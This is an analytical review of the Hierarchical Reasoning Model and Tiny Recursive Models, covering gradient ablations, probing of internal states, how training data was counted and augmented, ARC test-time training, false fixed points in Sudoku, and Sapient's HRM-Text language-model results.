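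A second state helped TRM, but removing one from HRM did not hurt performance. The difference in their gradients may explain this. HRM's one-step gradient does not train L to make successive updates build on one another, so a separate working memory may be of little use to it. TRM's longer gradient does train this. Training a single-state TRM with the one-step gradient would test this explanation. The benefit could also be specific to Sudoku, since Gao and colleagues' looped Transformer matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 with one state.

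Changing the gradient affected the score more than any other change in the table. With the one-step gradient, TRM scored 56.5%, barely above HRM's 55.0%. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect on ARC-AGI-1 in a two-layer model that looped eight times. It scored 22.5% when the gradient covered only the last loop, 39.5% when it covered the last five and 36.25% when it covered all eight. Part of HRM's shortfall therefore came from how it was trained, not from the number of levels.

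### Sapient's later case for two modules

Sapient's closest published response to these ablations is *HRM-Text*, from May 2026, which compares HRM with rival designs on language tasks. With one billion parameters and equal training computation, HRM scored 82.2% on DROP, a reading comprehension test, while a looped Transformer scored 76.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HRM scored 84.5% and a TRM of the same size scored 67.6%.

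That TRM trained unstably, and it was also at a disadvantage because Sapient's researchers had to halve its recursion to equalise computation. Each update in TRM runs all of its parameters, while each update in HRM runs only one of its two modules, or half of its parameters. When the researchers used the same schedule for both models at 0.6 billion parameters, TRM scored 78.5% on GSM8K and HRM 78.4%, but TRM needed about twice the computation.

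This is a reasonable argument for two modules, but it differs from the original one, which was that one module plans and the other carries out the plan. The new argument is that splitting the parameters means each update needs less computation. The extra parameters that hurt TRM's results on 1,000 Sudokus may also help when there are billions of words to learn from. However, Sapient developed its stabilising techniques for HRM, and they may suit TRM less well.

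In an independent test, *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models of 730 million parameters from scratch, all with the same depth and amount of text. Separate H and L states gave "mixed or negative returns". The clearest improvement came from looping only the middle layers, with ordinary layers before and after them, which raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Huang and colleagues added the separate states to a different kind of looped model, so their result doesn't directly contradict Sapient's scores, but it suggests that the two-state design is not a dependable improvement in itself.

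### What an observer can learn from the states

HRM produces no chain of thought to read, so an observer has to examine its internal states. The easiest way is to run the output network early and look at the draft answer. Wang and colleagues did this and saw what looked like a different method for each kind of puzzle. HRM seemed to try several routes at once in mazes and then drop the bad ones, and to search and backtrack in Sudoku. The drafts show which cells changed but not why, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say for certain what algorithm the network uses. Ren and Liu argue that it is closer to guessing.

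Because the roles of H and L vary by task, an observer also can't rely on examining the same state in every task. Rodrigues and Kang measured these differences. In Sudoku, setting z_H to zero in the last segment lowered the share of correct cells by 26 points, while zeroing z_L in any one segment they tested lowered it by less than a point. In mazes, replacing z_L with another maze's from the fifth segment onwards lowered the rate of valid routes by 43 to 56 points. Replacing z_H in the same way had little effect until the last segment.

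To find out what information the states contain, they then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact about the puzzle from a state. Using the final z_H, probes predicted whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy. A probe could do nearly as well on the second task by always answering "correct", because HRM gets about 82% of cells right.

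A probe may be able to read a fact from a state even if the model doesn't use that fact. To test whether HRM used what the probes found, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the state. This changed HRM's answers about as little as removing random directions did. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a state down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones.

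These results do not prove that HRM makes no use of the rules of Sudoku. It may store the same information in many directions, so that removing one changes little. But the results are a reason to be cautious about monitoring such a model with probes. A probe might correctly detect that a rule has been broken even though the network does not use that information to reach its answer.

The movement of the state as a whole may be more useful. In 200 Sudokus, the size of the updates to z_H fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 when HRM solved the puzzle. When HRM failed, the state kept moving. Continued movement could therefore be a sign that the answer is probably wrong, though it would not show where the mistake was.

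## What the model learned from about 1,000 examples

Wang and colleagues report training on about 1,000 examples for each benchmark, but what counts as an example differs between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original examples | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-Hard | 1,000 mazes | 1,000 mazes |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 1,000 puzzles | about 1 million puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 960 tasks with 3,988 pairs | 3,633,426 pairs |

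The figure of 1,000 examples is most literally true for mazes, because Wang and colleagues trained HRM on exactly 1,000 of them, without augmentation. Training compares all 900 cells of each maze with the solution, which provides much more feedback than a single right-or-wrong mark would. Even so, solving 74.5% of new mazes is the paper's clearest success with 1,000 examples.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) paper expands its Sudoku training set by exchanging digits and reordering bands, the strips of three rows. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), which uses the same training data, reports 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. The copies add no new logic, but they make it harder for a model to memorise particular grids. An independent reproduction, *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*, trained a model for 52,080 updates on 384 puzzles at a time, or about 20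 million scored answers, all derived from 1,000 puzzles. That model solved 53% of the test set, close to the HRM paper's 55.0%.

The "near-perfect" Sudoku result comes from the model trained on Sudoku-Extreme-Full, which has 3,831,994 training puzzles rather than 1,000. The paper's introduction names the full dataset just after saying that HRM needs 1,000 examples, but the abstract doesn't mention it, so a reader would naturally conclude that 1,000 puzzles were enough. The paper's plots of depth, convergence and stopping, and its comparison with mouse cortex, also come from models trained on the full data, so they may not describe the model trained on 1,000 puzzles, which scored 55.0%.

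For ARC-AGI-1, the roughly 1,000 examples are tasks. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, who worked with the official code, count 960 in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026): 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 160 tasks from the related benchmark ConceptARC. The HRM paper's statement that the model used "only the official dataset" is therefore not quite right. Each task has about four input-output pairs. The code requests up to 1,000 altered versions of each task and discards duplicates, which leaves about 3.6 million pairs.

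### Training on the evaluation tasks

If an evaluation task has three demonstration pairs and one test input, HRM trains on the three pairs and is scored on its output for the test input. ARC Prize does not consider this leakage, because the model never sees the test pairs during training.

ARC Prize calls HRM's training on the demonstration pairs test-time training, which means adjusting a model's parameters on the tasks it is about to solve. HRM starts from random parameters, so ARC Prize considers it fundamentally similar to Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's "ARC-AGI without pretraining", which trains a new network on each puzzle. In both cases, training on the demonstration pairs stores a program for the task in the network's parameters.

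The network infers each task's rule during hours of training, and once trained, it applies the rules it has learned. Neri and colleagues therefore say that it is tested on new inputs for familiar tasks, not on unseen tasks.

It also means that ARC Prize could not test a finished model on its hidden tasks. It had to train HRM with their demonstration pairs included, so these results test the training method and not one fixed set of parameters:

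| Semi-private test | Tasks | Score | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 32% | 9 h 16 min | $148.50 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 2% | 12 h 35 min | $201 |

HRM's score on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks is about nine points below its score on the public ones. ARC Prize considers this gap to be at the high end of normal variation, since nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty. If HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected its hidden-task score to fall to perhaps 10% or less. With only 100 hidden tasks, chance alone can move the score by about nine points either way.

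The model's score on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 5.0% on the public set to 2% on the semi-private set. The two sets are equally difficult by design, but chance could explain the fall, because 5% of 120 tasks is six tasks and 2% is two or three. ARC Prize does not regard 2% as meaningful progress on the benchmark.

### What HRM gains from other tasks and altered copies

To see how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it on the 400 evaluation tasks alone. It scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on all 960 tasks. ARC Prize concludes that HRM gains little from other tasks and that most of its score comes from "memorizing solutions" to the tasks it is tested on. This can only mean memorising each task's rule, since the test answers were not in the training data.

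However, ten points is a quarter of the score, and training on some of the remaining 400 tasks could still improve results on others. A stricter experiment would train a separate model on each task. ARC Prize didn't have time for this, but speculated that the result would be close to Liao and Gu's 21%. If so, training on many tasks together would roughly double HRM's score, a substantial benefit.

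ARC Prize also found that HRM needed fewer than 1,000 altered versions per task. It came close to its maximum accuracy with 300 and within 4% of it with 30. The altered versions helped more in training than in the final vote on the answer, though the vote can still matter in related models. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that TRM's first answer was right on 40.00% of tasks with a vote over 1,000 versions, and on 29.25% with one unaltered input.

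### The puzzle identifier

HRM's input is a single grid and a puzzle identifier, never a task's demonstration pairs together. The identifier is a learned list of numbers that stands for one version of a task, so a rotated copy has a different identifier from the original. In training, the model learns which rule goes with each identifier, and at test time it uses the identifier to select the rule.

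HRM's identifiers for ARC-AGI-1 have far more parameters than its network. Neri and colleagues count 27,276,290 parameters in the network and 448,720,384 in the table of identifiers. Each identifier has 512 numbers, so the table holds 876,407 identifiers. HRM uses only one for any given grid, so 27 million is a fair measure of the network that does the computing, but it is only about 6% of the parameters HRM learns for this benchmark.

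Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how much TRM, which has the same kind of identifier, depends on it. With a blank or random identifier, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that an identifier may work as a key to a stored program, which the network then runs, but they did not look inside the model to check. The model needs the right identifier to select a rule, so a score of zero is not surprising and is not evidence that the model had memorised test answers.

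A new task has no trained identifier, so HRM can't attempt it until someone trains it on that task's demonstration pairs. HRM's authors told ARC Prize that they had also tried supplying the demonstrations as input. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but identifiers did significantly better on ARC's small dataset. They added that changing the design would be a complex engineering challenge. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

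Later work aims to reduce the computation needed for the retraining. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes training a TRM on 1,280 public tasks for 48 hours on four H100 graphics processors, then fine-tuning it on new tasks within the computing limits of the ARC Prize competition. *How to Train Your HRM* studies a similar schedule for HRM, with a final stage that trains a specialised model for each task.

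### Failures on easy Sudokus

Sudoku is a better test of whether HRM has learned something general. Every puzzle follows the same rules, HRM needs no retraining for a new one, and Wang and colleagues made sure that no test puzzle was an altered version of a training puzzle.

Ren and Liu tested HRM on extremely easy puzzles, made by removing one row or one cell from a completed grid. HRM often found the answer in an early segment and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it never solved some puzzles with a single empty cell. On the hard test puzzles, by contrast, it kept a correct answer once it had found one.

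Ren and Liu attribute the model's failures on easy puzzles to its training. The training puzzles are very hard, and the one-step gradient trains each segment to solve them outright. The model gets little practice with nearly finished grids until late in training, when its own partial solutions become good enough to serve as easier puzzles. Ren and Liu added a simpler copy of each training puzzle, with some of the empty cells filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard test set from 55.0% to 59.9%.

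### Sudden solutions and false fixed points

Ren and Liu also tracked the model's error on individual hard puzzles from segment to segment. The error typically fell quickly at first and then stayed level for many segments. In successful runs, it finally dropped abruptly to zero. Some unsuccessful runs wandered without settling, while others settled at a false fixed point, a stable state that gives a wrong answer.

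One closely examined puzzle had two competing fixed points, one true and one false. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when its starting state was nearer the true one, but when it started nearer the false one, it stayed at the false one for many segments or never left.

To explain why HRM gets stuck, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in its answers:

E = Σ max(0, n − 1)

Here n is the number of times a digit appears in a given row, column or box, and the sum covers every digit in every row, column and box. A row with three 5s adds 2 to E, and a correct grid has an E of zero. On the way from the false fixed point to the true one, E rose slightly before it fell to zero. A process that only reduced conflicts would therefore stay at the wrong answer. Ren and Liu caution that it would be premature to say HRM works by minimising E.

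The other remedies give HRM more chances to avoid such traps. Relabelling swaps the digits to make nine equivalent versions of a puzzle. Bootstrapping runs ten checkpoints from the second half of training. Both methods choose the answer by a vote among the runs that stop by themselves.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Bootstrapping | 64.2% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% |
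| Bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4% |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Easier puzzles and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| Easier puzzles and relabelling | 78.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The original 55.0% came from one run per puzzle, while the full method behind the 96.9% needs 90 runs if ten checkpoints each solve nine versions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On Maze-Hard, bootstrapping alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, and adding a version with the start and end swapped raised it to 93.3%. Most maze failures came from unstable answers rather than false fixed points.

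*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports results consistent with false fixed points in TRM. Its method runs several noisy attempts in parallel and uses the model's stopping signal to choose among them. Glass and colleagues report that it scores 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme.

### Guessing or refinement

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, because it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, and further segments give it more chances to reach a correct one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* describes the process as iterative refinement, partly because the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over 16 segments. These findings are compatible, because the average would also fall smoothly if HRM solved each puzzle suddenly but solved different puzzles in different segments. Ren and Liu's own average also falls smoothly.

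Some of the evidence that the model guesses is also weak. Sudden solutions might be expected in a hard Sudoku, because one correct digit can settle many others. Ren and Liu argue that extra attempts would help a deliberate solver less, but voting helps almost any solver whose mistakes vary between attempts, including language models that write out their reasoning.

The relabelling result is stronger evidence. Swapping digits does not change a puzzle's logic, and HRM was trained on such swaps throughout, yet it can solve one version of a puzzle and fail on another. It has therefore not fully learned rules that apply equally to every digit. "Guessing" is still a misleading word for a deterministic process that gets most cells right even when it fails. HRM seems to refine its answer until it reaches a stable state, and to have no reliable way to leave that state if the answer is wrong.

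### HRM-Text

Sapient used a much larger training set for its language model, HRM-Text. It trained the one-billion-parameter version on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. According to *HRM-Text*, the training run took 46 hours on 16 H100 processors and cost about $1,472.

Besides its 82.2% on DROP and 84.5% on GSM8K, the model scored 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On DROP, GSM8K and MATH, it beat all the open models in Sapient's comparison, which had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and had used 96 to 432 times as much training computation. On MMLU, it scored lower than the best of them, Ouro 1.4B, which got 67.4%.

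HRM-Text also uses some written reasoning. Sapient Intelligence removed long reasoning traces from the training data, but its model card, *HRM-Text-1B*, recommends a step-by-step mode for mathematics. The card describes the model as a starting point for further training rather than a finished assistant. The model is weak at coding because its data included no code datasets.

Sapient changed more than the architecture. HRM-Text skipped the usual pretraining on ordinary text and trained only on instructions paired with responses, and training scored only the response. Sapient also used PrefixLM, an attention pattern that lets every token of the instruction draw on all the others, including later ones. A set of ablations with equal training computation tested these changes:

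| Model | Tokens scored | PrefixLM | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All | No | 40.6% | 38.2% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer | Response | No | 47.7% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| Transformer | Response | Yes | 53.2% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM | All | No | 43.7% | 42.7% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| HRM | Response | No | 50.6% | 62.4% | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| HRM | Response | Yes | 60.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

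The table separates the effect of the architecture from the effects of the training objective and the attention pattern. With the final settings, replacing the Transformer with HRM adds seven to ten points on each of these tests. The new objective and PrefixLM together add more to HRM's scores, with gains of 12 points on MATH, 17 on MMLU, 18 on GSM8K and 39 on DROP. HRM's advantage over the Transformer may come partly from recurrence in general, since RINS, another recurrent design, scored 79.9% on DROP with about the same computation.

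Every model in the ablations trained on the same data mixture, so the ablations do not isolate the effect of the data. Much of the mixture came from collections such as FLAN, which turn existing language tasks into instructions and responses, so the models trained on material that resembles the benchmarks. Direct overlap between the training data and the benchmarks seems to have mattered little. Sapient found significant overlap only for DROP, and HRM-Text still scored 81.1% on the DROP questions that had none.

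The ordinary Transformer scored 75.3% on DROP, above the 71.5% of Olmo 3 7B, a conventional model that had used about 250 times as much computation. Much of HRM-Text's efficiency therefore does not depend on the HRM architecture, and the data and objective could account for it. To measure the data's share, Sapient would have to train both architectures on ordinary web text as well, but the paper reports no such experiment.
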